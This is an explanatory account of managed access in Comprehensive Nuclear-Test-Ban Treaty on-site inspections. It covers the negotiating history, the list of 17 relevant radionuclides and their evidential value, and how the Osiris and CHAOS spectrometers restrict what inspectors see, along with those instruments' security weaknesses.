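Suppose seismometers locate several aftershocks beneath a restricted-access site that contains a military radar. The inspectors ask to enter and collect underground gas. The host fears they will learn how the radar works, so it offers to have soldiers collect the gas while the inspectors watch from the boundary. The inspectors object that they could not be sure where the gas came from.

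The host could then offer to take two inspectors in along an agreed route, with the radar switched off and its equipment covered. That would probably satisfy both sides. But if the host makes no further offer, the inspectors cannot force their way in, and nobody at the site has the authority to overrule the host.

The host makes the final decision, but paragraph 88 requires it to take its treaty obligations into account, and it still has a duty to provide alternative means. That duty requires only "every reasonable effort", so a host can try honestly, fail to satisfy the team, and still have done what the treaty requires. In the radar case, the inspection would then end with the main question unanswered and no clear breach. A host that refused even to discuss an alternative would be much easier to fault.

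The team has no power to decide which of these has happened. It continues with the rest of the inspection, because a disagreement over one part must not delay the others. Its report must describe the extent of access, the alternative means the host provided, and how well the host cooperated. Inspectors who disagree with the report may have their own observations attached. Tabassi and colleagues expect the Executive Council to give heavy weight to the host's cooperation when it examines the case.

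If the Council thinks further action may be necessary, it can refer the matter to the conference of all members. The conference can suspend a state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or bring the issue to the attention of the United Nations. States can also take a dispute over the treaty's meaning to the International Court of Justice, but only if both sides agree. None of these steps is likely to get an inspector into the radar site before the inspection ends. The host's main incentive to compromise is that it may later have to explain its refusal to the other members.

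Managed access applies only once an inspection is under way, and gives a state no right to keep the team out of the country. A state that refuses an approved inspection is violating the treaty, as Tabassi and colleagues point out. (It does not have to accept two inspections at the same time.)

Under routine nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities that states have declared, to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors know in advance which sites they will visit, and an operator can agree on protective arrangements well before they arrive. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, every inspection is a challenge inspection, which a state requests because it suspects a violation, and it may take place at a site that nobody has declared.

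IAEA safeguards also provide for managed access, under the Model Additional Protocol, but a test-ban host has much less time to prepare. The inspection team may arrive within six days of the request, and by then the host may need to know what is sensitive across 1,000 square kilometres.

### Where the rules came from

The negotiators had a recent model in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, a year before the test-ban talks began in Geneva. Its challenge inspections also use managed access. The host may cover "sensitive displays, stores, and equipment", a phrase the test-ban treaty repeats exactly, and may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide alternative means.

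The test-ban list omits some of the convention's measures, including logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random. Test-ban inspections are also harder to start. They need a vote in favour, whereas a chemical weapons challenge inspection goes ahead unless the convention's executive council votes to stop it.

The sharpest disagreement over access was between the United States and Israel, which were otherwise close. Rebecca Johnson describes it in *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The United States accepted that a state might need to protect certain facilities, but wanted full access to be the rule and restrictions the exception. Israel worried that its neighbours would use the treaty to demand frequent inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona. It wanted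 the right to exclude locations at the start of an inspection and to exempt sensitive facilities for reasons of national security, property rights, or health and safety.

Israel's proposal also required a state that denied access to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that no nuclear explosion had taken place there, and barred it from using the exemption to hide a test. Russia likewise wanted to let a host exclude part of the area if it gave convincing evidence that the part had no connection with the suspicious event.

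China, India and Pakistan put more effort into making inspections difficult to launch. All three wanted compulsory consultation first. China proposed up to three days of it, followed by up to three weeks for consideration and preparation. Pakistan warned against "hasty" inspections and doubted the American argument that evidence would fade quickly, because a well-hidden test might leave hardly any gas or aftershocks to find. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* (1997), these countries, along with Russia and Israel, feared that others would use inspections to harass them politically or spy on their military facilities.

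The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly and suggested phased inspections, with more intrusive work only if early results left doubt. It first proposed three phases in June 1994 and cut them to two the following year. Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed the two-phase plan.

According to the Acronym Institute's *1996*, the draft treaty contained about 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed text by January 1996. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador and new chair of the talks, chose inspections as the first main issue to tackle. Canadian ambassador Mark Moher coordinated the subject, according to the committee's report to the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place. In February, Iran and Australia each proposed a complete draft treaty, and both combined a presumption of access with two phases of inspection.

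Ramaker's own texts of May and June 1996 combined parts of both sides' positions. Inspectors have a right of access, as the United States wanted, but the host makes the final decision on access each time. Restricted-access sites have a maximum size and inspectors may still ask to enter them, so Israel did not get an unlimited right to exclude places. The rule that delays entry to buildings keeps part of the American idea of phases.

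Russia and Israel thought these provisions did not address all their concerns, but other delegations persuaded them not to reopen the text. China held out for requiring two-thirds of the Council, or 34 votes, to start an inspection, while Ramaker's draft required a simple majority, or 26. In August the United States accepted a threshold of 30. This was the only substantive change to the June text, and the managed access rules stayed the same.

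Israel signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. In *Israel and the CTBT*, an article for the Israeli security institute INSS, Bar (2010) called for the inspection procedures to be completed so that other states could not misuse them to expose security information or apply political pressure. Bar described Israel as a small country "brimming with sensitive security facilities". The limit of 50 square kilometres constrains such a country more than one with a few remote bases, because a single inspection area could contain many places it wants to protect.

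## Which radionuclides count as relevant to a nuclear test

The treaty does not name the isotopes inspectors may look for. Paragraph 89(b) of the Protocol, in the CTBTO's published text, refers only to "types and energies of radiation relevant to the purpose of the inspection". Working Group B has since turned this phrase into a list of 17 isotopes.

A list of permitted gamma-ray energies would be closer to the wording, but it would work badly because different isotopes emit gamma rays at almost the same energy. Kreek, Buckley and Wild, in *Initial Recommendations for Restricting Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Measurements of Radionuclides for On-Site Inspections*, give the example of a peak near 80 keV. (They wrote the paper in the late 1990s at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory.) The peak could come from cerium-144, which fission produces in quantity, but also from barium-133, an industrial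 isotope, or thorium-231, a decay product of natural uranium. To tell them apart, an analyst has to check whether each isotope's other peaks are present in the right proportions. If the detector recorded only a few energy bands, the analyst could mistake one isotope for another, and the readings could also reveal a peak that the host wanted to hide.

### From seven isotopes to 17

Kreek and colleagues worked from a list that the United States had proposed in a paper on sampling equipment. It included seven solid isotopes that a gamma spectrometer can identify: cerium-141, cerium-144, neodymium-147, barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140, and zirconium-95 and its decay product niobium-95. It also included four forms of xenon and one of argon, both gases.

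The UN's *Contribution to the OSI Operational Manual* (2000) offered four pages of tables on radioactive indicators for the draft inspection manual, but experts at the 2011 workshop were still asking for more discussion of the isotopes. The present list comes from a January 2012 paper by the treaty organisation. *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System Development* (Caffrey, Egger and colleagues, 2015) reproduces the list and describes Osiris, a germanium spectrometer whose software shows inspectors the listed isotopes and hides most others.

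The 2012 list keeps all seven solid isotopes and adds ten, including iodine-131, which Kreek and colleagues had classed as an industrial isotope that inspectors might confuse with a relevant one. Five of the ten are isotopes of iodine, tellurium and caesium, which are volatile and can escape from an explosion as vapour. Zirconium and cerium are refractory, meaning they solidify at high temperatures and tend to stay in the melted rock. Friese, Kephart and Lucas (2013), in *Comparison of radionuclide ratios in atmospheric nuclear explosions and nuclear releases*, note that an underground explosion may leak only gases and volatile elements. The longer list gives inspectors more to find in that case, which is probably one reason for it.

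The half-lives in this table are from Caffrey and colleagues. Where two isotopes share a row, the first decays into the second.

| Isotope | Half-life | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99, technetium-99m | 2.7 days, 6 hours | Fission in the past few weeks, or a medical source |
| Tellurium-132, iodine-132 | 3.2 days, 2.3 hours | Fission in the past few weeks |
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | Fission in the past two or three months, or a medical source |
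| Neodymium-147 | 11 days | Fission in the past few months |
| Barium-140, lanthanum-140 | 12.8 days, 1.7 days | Fission in the past few months; their ratio gives a date only in the first ten days or so |
| Cerium-141 | 33 days | Fission in the past year; gives a date when compared with cerium-144 |
| Ruthenium-103 | 39 days | Fission in the past year |
| Zirconium-95, niobium-95 | 64 days, 35 days | Fission in the past year or two; their ratio gives a date for the first several months |
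| Cerium-144, praseodymium-144 | 285 days, 17 minutes | Fission in the past several years |
| Rhodium-106 | 30 seconds | Fission in the past several years, through its parent ruthenium-106 (374 days) |
| Caesium-134 | 2.1 years | Long exposure to neutrons in a reactor |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Fission at any time since the 1940s |

A radionuclide with a short half-life can still be useful to inspectors if a longer-lived one keeps producing it. Rhodium-106 has a half-life of only seconds, but decaying ruthenium-106 replenishes it for years. Ruthenium-106 emits no gamma rays itself, so inspectors look for those from rhodium-106.

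The list has to cover a long period because Caffrey and colleagues expect that an inspection could take place from a few weeks to two years after the event. Iodine, tellurium, barium and lanthanum dominate the spectrum at first. Zirconium-95, niobium-95 and cerium-141 dominate after three or four months, and cerium-144, ruthenium-106 and caesium-134 after about a year. In *Radionuclide Observables for the Platte Underground Nuclear Test on 14 April 1962*, Burnett and Milbrath (2016) calculated that the combined activity of the 17 radionuclides falls by 99.7 per cent between one week and two years after an explosion.

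The treaty's distant monitoring stations use a much longer list. Hoffman (2024) puts it at 83 isotopes, and De Geer's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: relevant radionuclides* (2001) proposed 96, four of them either residues of nuclear fuel or added tracers. A host has more reason to insist on a short list for inspections, because an inspector can put a detector next to a particular building, while a monitoring station can measure only what the wind carries to it.

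Caesium-134 differs from the other 16 relevant radionuclides because an explosion produces almost none of it. Inspectors can use it to show that contamination came from a reactor. "Relevant" therefore covers evidence that clears the host as well as evidence of a violation.

### Why xenon and argon are separate

All 17 isotopes are solids that settle as particles. Gases need different equipment, and measuring them reveals less. To measure xenon, inspectors first separate it from the other elements in a sample of air or underground gas. Kreek and colleagues expected this step to remove any other isotopes the detector might pick up, so they saw no particular need to restrict the detector's output.

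Argon-37 emits no gamma ray that a spectrometer could use, so it is not on the gamma list. It forms when neutrons strike calcium in soil or rock, and its half-life is 35 days. *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (Aalseth, Day and colleagues, 2010) describes a counter that holds the gas inside the detector. It can measure 45 millibecquerels in a cubic metre of air, or about one decay every 22 seconds. Argon-37 is useful as independent evidence because it is a sign of neutrons and does not come directly from fission.

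Both gases also have civilian sources. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) examines how power reactors produce and release argon-37, and notes that plants making medical isotopes can release xenon in the same proportions as a nuclear explosion.

### What ratios can show

Kreek and colleagues call the amounts and ratios of isotopes "critical" to deciding whether an explosion has occurred, because reactors produce and release almost all the isotopes on their list. NDC.be, Belgium's national data centre for the treaty, reports in its *Summary of activities in 2023* that several monitoring stations detected small amounts of cerium-144 in March 2023. Cerium-144 is on the inspection list, but an analyst cannot tell from its presence alone what released it.

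Like zirconium-95 and niobium-95, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 can be used to date an event. Lanthanum-140 builds up from barium-140 in the same way but much faster, and after nine days their ratio has reached 96 per cent of its final value. An inspection may take that long to begin, so the ratio will usually be too close to its final value to date the event by the time inspectors can measure it.

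The ratio of cerium-141 to cerium-144 halves about every 37 days. Both are isotopes of the same element, so heat and groundwater affect them almost equally once they have formed. But the analyst needs to know the initial ratio, which depends on which material fissioned.

Telling an explosion from a reactor release is harder than dating it. Friese and colleagues compared measurements from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents with those from two nuclear explosions, a US cratering test in 1968 and a Chinese atmospheric test in 1976. They corrected all the ratios for decay since the event:

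| Ratio | What they found |
|---|---|
| Iodine-131 to tellurium-132 | Varied about a hundredfold, with little difference between reactors and explosions |
| Cerium-144 to cerium-141 | Similar at Chernobyl and in the Chinese test |
| Ruthenium-106 to ruthenium-103 | Somewhat lower in the US test than at Chernobyl |
| Caesium-134 to caesium-137 | About ten times higher in the reactor releases |

Caesium works well because of how caesium-134 forms. Fission produces hardly any of it directly. Most of it forms when stable caesium-133 absorbs a neutron, and caesium-133 takes days to build up as other fission products decay. A reactor supplies neutrons for months or years, but an explosion is over long before much caesium-133 exists. Friese and colleagues found no caesium-134 in the data from either explosion, so they used the detection limit in their comparison. They acknowledge that four events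 are a small sample, but the physical explanation is strong.

The caesium ratio alone can't show whether a test took place. Soil with a high ratio can contain explosion debris as well as reactor contamination, and a low ratio can come from old reactor waste whose caesium-134 has decayed.

### Does "presence or absence" allow amounts?

The strict reading of "presence or absence" is also the most natural one. Paragraph 89(b) applies the phrase to "measurements of radionuclide activity", and activity is an amount, so the host may apparently replace the number with a yes or no. The instrument would still have to measure amounts internally, because it identifies an isotope partly by the relative sizes of the isotope's peaks, so the dispute would be over what the instrument shows the inspectors.

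Inspectors can argue for seeing more than yes-or-no answers. Paragraph 69 authorises them to measure "levels of radioactivity", and the restriction is optional for the host. If yes-or-no answers leave the main question open, the host must still offer alternative means of answering it. A host with nothing to hide may also prefer to release amounts, since they could show that the contamination is too old to be from the suspected test or came from a reactor.

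The US designers assumed that inspectors would see how much of each isotope was present. Kreek and colleagues proposed a printout giving the activity of each listed isotope and its margin of error. Osiris shows a bar for each isotope whose height depends on the size of its peak. But the agreement that Caffrey and colleagues describe covers only which isotopes the instrument may report, not how much inspectors may learn about each one, so a host could accept all 17 isotopes and still object to the bars.

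A strict yes-or-no rule would leave inspectors with some useful evidence. Iodine-131 would point to recent fission, and caesium-134 to a reactor. Inspectors would lose the ratios used for dating, unless the instrument calculated a date internally and displayed only that. *CTBTO Developing An On-Site Inspection System Using Machine Learning* (Mitsyk, 2025) describes software that identifies isotopes and estimates the age of a mixture from its gamma spectrum. Displaying only the date would hide the amounts, but inspectors would have to trust a calculation they could not check.

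### Hard cases for the list

Caffrey and colleagues tested Osiris on simulated spectra from nine scenarios. Five involved no violation: debris from old tests, two kinds of reactor accident, a reprocessing waste site, and waste from making industrial or medical isotopes. Ground rich in natural uranium is another difficult case.

In 2010, 65 years after the first nuclear explosion, inspectors using the list at the Trinity site in New Mexico would have found only caesium-137. *Gamma and Decay Energy Spectroscopy Measurements of Trinitite* (Mercer, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) reports unrestricted measurements of the soil there. The strongest peaks came from europium-152, which forms when neutrons strike natural europium in the ground. That isotope would have helped inspectors distinguish the site of an explosion from land where fallout had drifted down.

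Other unlisted isotopes reveal how the bomb was built. The glass that the Trinity explosion made from desert soil still contains plutonium-239 from the fuel and barium-133, mostly from baratol, an explosive that was about 70 per cent barium nitrate. Mercer and colleagues also examined debris from a 1962 Nevada test, found no plutonium or americium, and inferred that its fuel had contained no plutonium. A host would therefore want to hide the absence of an isotope as well as its presence. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) describes isotopes of the actinides (the group that includes uranium and plutonium) as the most important forensic information in bomb debris.

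Short-lived isotopes should show whether there has been a new test at an old test site, but leftover plutonium complicates this because it occasionally splits spontaneously and keeps producing small amounts of fresh fission products. Helfand (2014), in *Short Lived Radionuclide Modeling from Nuclear Weapons Test Sites*, calculated which isotopes would still stand out after a new explosion. Only three of Helfand's eight best indicators are on the inspection list: zirconium-95, ruthenium-103 and neodymium-147. The other five, such as yttrium-91, mostly cover the same weeks and months, so without them inspectors lose a cross-check more than unique evidence. Helfand's figures depend on rough guesses about how much plutonium past weapons contained.

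Friese and colleagues studied the reactor accidents at Fukushima and Chernobyl, which released different mixtures of radionuclides. The particles that travelled far from Fukushima were almost all volatile elements, as they might be after a leak from an underground test. The explosion of Chernobyl's core also released refractory elements, so its debris would look much like that from an atmospheric explosion if judged only by which radionuclides were present. In both cases, caesium-134 points to a reactor. Caesium-136, which is not on the list of relevant radionuclides, would support that conclusion, but its half-life is only 13 days.

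**Reprocessing waste.** Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, usually after the fuel has cooled for years. A measurement limited to the listed isotopes would show caesium-137 and probably caesium-134, but no iodine or barium from recent fission. After 20 years, almost all the caesium-134 has decayed, and the waste looks like old fallout. Europium could then help distinguish the two. The used fuel in the Osiris report showed peaks from europium-154 but none from europium-152, the opposite of the pattern in Trinity soil. Measuring plutonium and americium would also identify the waste, but it could reveal what the plant had been making.

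**Medical isotope plants** are probably the hardest to tell from a test. Many of them irradiate uranium for a few days and extract molybdenum-99 soon afterwards, so they handle fresh fission products with very little caesium-134. Inspectors might find molybdenum-99, iodine-131 and tellurium-132, all of which an explosion also makes. Zirconium and cerium would be absent both if a plant leaked only the elements it extracts and if an underground test released only volatile elements. The plant's production records would support the host's explanation, as would an unlisted isotope with another purpose, such as the iridium-192 used in radiotherapy.

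Ground rich in natural uranium should produce none of the 17 relevant radionuclides in measurable amounts, so the correct result is a blank. A false positive could occur because bismuth-214, from the uranium-238 decay chain, has a peak at 609.3 keV, close to ruthenium-103's peak at 610.3 keV. Osiris avoids this overlap by relying on ruthenium-103's stronger peak at 497.1 keV.

Of the unlisted isotopes, uranium-235 would add the most here. Measuring it would help to distinguish ore from enriched uranium, but could also expose the work of an enrichment plant. Even in an unrestricted measurement, uranium-235 can be confused with natural radium-226, because both have peaks near 186 keV that a germanium detector can barely separate. Kreek and colleagues recommend checking for further uranium-235 peaks at 143.8 and 163.3 keV.

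### When a listed isotope is itself sensitive

Hiding unlisted isotopes does not protect a host whose secret is in the listed ones. Caffrey and colleagues ran Osiris on the spectrum of an experimental uranium fuel sample, measured 24 months after it came out of a test reactor in Idaho. The display hid several isotopes, including europium-154 and cobalt-60. But a user who clicked on caesium could see the sizes of both caesium peaks and this calculation:

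Cs-134 / Cs-137 = (5,312,731 / 5,664,162) × (0.851 / 0.976) = 0.82

The first fraction compares the counts in the two peaks. The second corrects for how often each isotope emits the gamma ray being counted, which happens in 85.1 per cent of caesium-137 decays and 97.6 per cent of caesium-134 decays. The result is approximate because this version of the software did not yet correct for the detector's efficiency at different energies.

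The ratio can reveal how heavily a reactor has used its fuel. Caesium-137 builds up roughly in proportion to the number of fissions. Caesium-134 needs two steps, since fission must first lead to caesium-133, which must then absorb a neutron. Doubling the time in a steady reactor therefore roughly doubles the caesium-137 but quadruples the caesium-134, and the ratio between them doubles. (This simple rule breaks down for very long irradiation.)

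The ratio halves about every 2.2 years after the fuel leaves the reactor, so the Idaho sample's ratio would have been about 1.5 when its irradiation ended. From the ratio alone, an analyst who didn't know that date could not tell the sample from less heavily used fuel that had just left the reactor with a ratio of 0.82. Cerium-144, which is on the list along with both caesium isotopes, decays faster than either of them, so comparing it with caesium-137 would help to settle the fuel's age.

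The ratio of iodine-131 to caesium-137 in a recently shut-down reactor depends on how long the reactor ran and when it stopped. During operation, the iodine reaches a steady level while the caesium keeps accumulating. *Deciphering the Measured Ratios of Iodine-131 to Cesium-137 at the Fukushima Reactors* (2011) used this ratio to analyse water samples from the damaged plant. Some samples had more iodine than expected if fission had ended before the accident, though iodine and caesium also behave differently in water.

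A host might have good reason to keep such details secret. Lightly used fuel yields plutonium that is better suited to weapons, because longer use builds up unwanted plutonium-240. A low caesium ratio in fuel recently removed from a reactor could therefore suggest that the reactor was making weapons material. The ratio might also help a rival estimate how hard a navy had run a naval reactor. The analyst would also need to know something about the reactor's design, since the same ratio can mean different things in different reactors.

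Weapon debris has a similar problem. The amount of ruthenium-106 can be a clue to whether a bomb used plutonium or uranium, and an analyst can infer that amount from rhodium-106, which is on the list. For debris less than a few years old, the bars on the Osiris display could provide this clue without showing any plutonium.

Material is much harder to keep secret once it has escaped into the air. *Measurement of airborne fission products in Chapel Hill, NC, USA* (2011) reports that air filters in North Carolina caught caesium from Fukushima, with 0.070 atoms of caesium-134 for each atom of caesium-137. That corresponds to an activity ratio of about 1.0, which identified the source as a reactor even though the filters were across the Pacific.

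For material that is still contained, the instrument could report only whether the caesium ratio is above a set level, such as 0.1. This would keep much of the ratio's value for recognising a reactor release while hiding how heavily the reactor had used its fuel. The result would become less useful as the material aged, since a ratio that started at 1.5 would fall below 0.1 after about nine years.

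## How a gamma spectrometer is built to hide most of what it records

A host that accepts the list of 17 isotopes still needs an instrument that reports only those isotopes, because an ordinary spectrometer also detects sources well beyond the spot inspectors are measuring. Caffrey, Alston and colleagues (2018), in *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System-Integration and Field-Testing Report*, calculated where the counts come from when a detector stands on a tripod a metre above evenly contaminated ground. For caesium-137, 57 per cent of the counts in the peak come from within 10 metres, but 10 per cent come from more than 68 metres away. A strong source inside a building could therefore show up in a reading taken in the field next to it.

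A measurement restriction is a limit built into an instrument or its software so that it reports only relevant information. Older papers call this "blinding". Kreek and colleagues considered two designs. In one, the instrument records and analyses the whole spectrum but reports only the relevant isotopes. In the other, it records and analyses only selected energy regions, or windows.

### Limit the report or limit the spectrum

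Kreek and colleagues recommended limiting the report, mainly because an analyst needs all of an isotope's peaks to be sure of identifying it. Narrow windows also make it harder to measure a peak's area, because the software has to estimate the background beneath the peak from the counts on either side, and a narrow window includes few of those.

Conditions also change from place to place. A strong source nearby can swamp the low-energy part of the spectrum, and an analyst would then switch to an isotope's higher-energy peaks, which windows fixed in advance might exclude. Two gamma rays that arrive together can also create a false peak at their combined energy, and a high-energy ray can create one 511 or 1,022 keV below its true energy. The size of these effects depends on the sample and the detector, so nobody can choose windows that allow for all of them.

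The two designs also leave different things in the instrument:

| | Limited report | Limited spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| What the instrument holds during a measurement | The whole spectrum | Counts in the chosen windows |
| What a thief could take | Everything, if the instrument saves it or someone reaches the memory in time | The windows, and anything they reveal about other isotopes |
| What an analyst could re-examine later | Everything, if the instrument saves it | Only the windows |

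The detector crystal responds to every gamma ray, even when the spectrum is limited to protect the host. Someone who tampered with the electronics between the crystal and the windows could therefore collect the full spectrum.

Kreek and colleagues proposed a "transparent black-box" to make a limited report safe. The computer would start from a CD-ROM and have nowhere permanent to write data. The user could not leave the measuring program, which would erase its memory after each analysis. Only a printout would remain, with a code calculated from its contents so that anyone could check its authenticity. Radio shielding and filtered power would make it harder to smuggle data out, and both sides would inspect and seal the equipment. Livermore had already built a portable spectrometer for US customs officers that neither displayed nor saved its spectra.

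The drawback is that nobody can recheck the original measurement. An inspector who suspects that the software has mistaken one peak for another can only measure again, and by then a short-lived isotope may have decayed.

### Calibrating without seeing the spectrum

The US prototype, Osiris, limits what it reports and always hides its spectra from the user. Its designers adapted the software from PINS, an Idaho National Laboratory instrument that identifies the contents of chemical munitions and has an option to hide its spectra. In 2015 the hardware was a commercial germanium spectrometer with its own refrigerator, a 12-hour battery, and a rugged notebook computer.

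The operator has to calibrate the energy scale before measuring anything. The spectrometer sorts electrical pulses by size into 8,192 channels, and calibration establishes which energy each channel represents. The operator first puts a container of potassium chloride in front of the detector. The software adjusts the amplification until the potassium-40 peak, at 1,461 keV, falls near channel 3,989. Each channel then covers about 0.366 keV.

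The operator next measures a weak source, usually europium-152, which emits gamma rays at a dozen or so well-known energies. On an ordinary spectrometer, a trained operator would look at the spectrum and match the peaks to those energies by eye. Osiris can't allow this, because the spectrum may also contain peaks from something sensitive nearby. Caffrey and colleagues therefore automated the matching:

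1. The software lists every clear peak it finds, whatever the source.
2. It picks two of them and assumes that they are europium's peaks at 121.78 and 1,408.02 keV.
3. It draws a straight line relating channel to energy through those two points, and uses the line to predict where the next europium peak should be.
4. If it finds a peak there, it adds the peak to the line and goes on to the next energy.
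5. It repeats this with other pairs and keeps the pair that accounts for the most europium peaks.

In one test, the correct pair of peaks was in channels 332.58 and 3,853.79. A line through those points puts the peak in channel 941.77 at 344.31 keV, close to the 344.28 keV gamma ray that europium-152 emits. The final line matched all 13 known energies, one of them from a natural background peak, to within 0.1 per cent. During the 100-second measurement, the operator saw only the expected calibration peaks growing on the screen, without the background beneath them.

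If the energy scale were just 0.9 per cent too high, the software would misidentify caesium-137, at 661.7 keV, as iodine-132, at 667.7 keV. Inspectors would then mistake contamination that could be decades old for a sign of fission within the past few weeks.

### From peaks to bars

Once the measurement starts, Osiris analyses the growing spectrum every ten seconds. To find peaks, it slides a pattern along the spectrum, made up of a raised block as wide as a typical peak and a lower block on each side. The blocks cancel out over a flat background, but the total rises over a peak. The software also has a list of peaks it must check, and if the search misses one, it tries to fit a peak at the expected energy anyway.

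Fitting means finding the combination of peak shapes and background that best matches the counts. The software fits overlapping peaks together. Caffrey and colleagues give an example from reactor fuel, with overlapping peaks from caesium-137 at 661.7 keV, iodine-132 at 667.7 keV and antimony-125 at 671.1 keV. Antimony-125 isn't on the inspection list, but the software has to measure its peak to get the area of the iodine peak right. An instrument with windows might have discarded those counts. Osiris treats a peak as detected only if its area is at least three times the uncertainty in the background beneath it.

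The software then compares the peak energies with a library of isotopes, and it can mislabel a peak. In fuel that had been out of a reactor for 24 months, Osiris labelled a small peak at 671.4 keV as iodine-132, which could not have survived that long. A spectroscopist using a conventional program assigned the peak to antimony-125. The error need not mislead an inspector, because the iodine-132 bar on the display depends on the peak at 667.7 keV. But an inspector who could see only the filtered results would have struggled to catch it.

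Osiris has a separate rule for rhodium-106. The isotope's strongest peak, at 511.9 keV, is very close to a peak at 511.0 keV that appears in nearly every spectrum. That peak comes from positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, which produce gamma rays of this energy when they meet electrons. Osiris therefore uses rhodium-106's second-strongest peak, at 621.9 keV, but iodine-132 has a peak at 621.2 keV, too close for even a germanium detector to separate reliably. If the software finds strong iodine-132 peaks elsewhere in the spectrum, it does not report rhodium-106.

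This avoids a false positive but can cause a false negative, since fresh fission debris contains both rhodium-106 and iodine-132. An inspector who sees no rhodium should check the iodine-132 bar before concluding that none is present. The problem fades within a month, as the tellurium that produces iodine-132 falls to about 0.15 per cent of its original amount. Rhodium-106 remains detectable for years, so a later measurement can still find it.

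The software filters the results only after all these steps. By then it has measured peaks from europium, cobalt and anything else it identified, but it displays only the relevant isotopes, calibration peaks and three natural background signals. The isotopes appear as a row of 17 bars.

The background signals come from potassium-40 and the decay chains of uranium-238 and thorium-232. Steady background bars show that the detector is counting and that its energy scale is about right. Without them, an inspector looking at 17 empty bars couldn't tell clean ground from a broken detector. By 2018 Osiris also displayed the width of the potassium-40 peak, because widening peaks are often the first sign that a germanium detector is failing.

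These bars do not show that the filter reports every listed isotope, because software that secretly dropped every zirconium-95 peak would still display potassium-40 correctly. To test for such omissions, the inspectors would need to put a source containing some of the listed isotopes in front of the detector and see whether the right bars rose.

The background bars reveal very little. The version of Osiris described in *Osiris Validation & Verification Report* (Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton, 2019) uses lead-214 to detect the uranium-238 chain. Lead-214 comes after radium in the chain, and refining removes the radium from uranium. The bar would therefore respond to ore or ordinary soil but hardly at all to the refined uranium in a fuel plant or weapon.

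### The holes in the 2015 prototype

The 2015 software hid the spectrum, but the hardware around it did not. Caffrey and colleagues listed three weaknesses:

- A small computer on top of the spectrometer had its own screen, which could display gamma spectra.
- The same small computer saved spectra on a removable memory card.
- The notebook computer stored its spectra without encryption.

An inspector could have bypassed the filter by looking at the wrong screen or taking the card. The same model of spectrometer had already been taken to the 2014 field exercise in Jordan.

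The designers planned to encrypt the stored spectra and have the manufacturer, ORTEC, remove the small computer. They also planned outdoor tests during 2016 and 2017, including some with uranium-235 and plutonium-239 sources nearby to see whether the filter reliably hid them. Finally, they wanted to demonstrate Osiris to potential inspectors and pass the design to a commercial manufacturer.

### Osiris after 2015

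Most of this happened. In 2016 the team replaced the spectrometer with another ORTEC model. The standard version of the new model kept the latest spectrum in memory even when switched off, and another computer could download it. So ORTEC modified the Osiris units to erase that memory whenever anyone unplugged the cable to the control computer.

In March 2017 the team took two Osiris systems to the former Nevada Test Site, where they identified zirconium-95 and niobium-95 from a source placed on ground contaminated by old tests. On the last day, a storm blew away the box sheltering a computer, and the cable pulled the spectrometer one metre to the ground. ORTEC found no damage. By October 2018 the team had licensed Osiris to ORTEC and written a 100-page manual.

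The 2018 report does not describe the planned tests with uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Those tests were arguably the most important ones for a host, because they would have tested the filter on the materials that most need to be hidden.

Krebs, one of the Idaho team, described an earlier design in which nobody could save a spectrum and the instrument erased everything at shutdown. By 2018, Osiris instead encrypted each full spectrum and kept it on the notebook's hard disk. It also stored a digital fingerprint of the file so that anyone who later decrypted it could check that the data had not changed.

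The public key used to encrypt the files travels with the instrument. Decrypting them requires a private key, which Caffrey and colleagues say should stay on a supervisory computer that never goes into the field. None of the three ordinary analysis programs they tried could read the encrypted files, even after they renamed the files to disguise them.

This makes a second review possible, but somebody has to hold the private key. If the Secretariat holds it, the host has to trust the Secretariat with its secrets. If the host holds it, the host can block any review. The Secretariat and the host could split the key so that decryption needs both of them, much as the treaty lets the two sides put a disputed photograph under joint seal.

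An inspector could get around the filter more simply by plugging the detector into a second notebook that lacks it, and could then see new spectra in full. Under the 2019 instructions for checking a new Osiris, the user connects the spectrometer to a computer running an ordinary program, such as ORTEC's Maestro, and then removes that program from the control computer before the system travels. The filter is therefore in the notebook's software, and the detector works without it. To prevent such a connection, the host's escorts would have to watch the cable, or both sides would have to seal the connectors.

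Osiris has also become more informative about the isotopes it shows. The 2015 version displayed peak areas, but by 2018 the software converted these into activities, with margins of error. It saves them in an unencrypted summary that users can read at any time. This helps inspectors, but a host that insisted on the treaty's "presence or absence" wording would want that feature switched off.

The September 2019 report covers version 1.7.9 of the software. By then the Idaho team had repeated five of the early tests at ORTEC's request. The report also adds a procedure for checking each new instrument. A host would need a procedure like this, because a test of one prototype is weak evidence about a unit built later.

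### CHAOS and gamma rays that arrive together

The British system, CHAOS, came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds the country's nuclear warheads. Its name stands for "Coincidence-based High-resolution Analysis for OSI Spectrometry", where OSI means on-site inspection. *CHAOS During an OSI* (Britton and Davies, 2019) starts from the problem that nobody has yet defined how strict the restriction must be. Inspectors might see full spectra, windows around the relevant peaks, or no spectra at all.

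Britton and Davies doubt that windows would protect the host. A gamma ray that escapes the detector after hitting one electron can deposit only up to a certain energy, just above which the counts drop sharply. The position of this step depends on the gamma ray's full energy, so it can reveal an isotope even when the isotope's peaks are hidden. For cobalt-60's gamma ray at 1,332 keV, the step is at about 1,118 keV. A window extending 15 keV to either side of rhodium-106's peak at 1,128 keV would include that step.

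A host could also object to the windows themselves. Britton and Davies imagine a host arguing that letting inspectors measure any energy associated with actinides such as uranium and plutonium would break its Non-Proliferation Treaty commitments. Accepting that argument would leave a trained analyst no part of the spectrum to examine.

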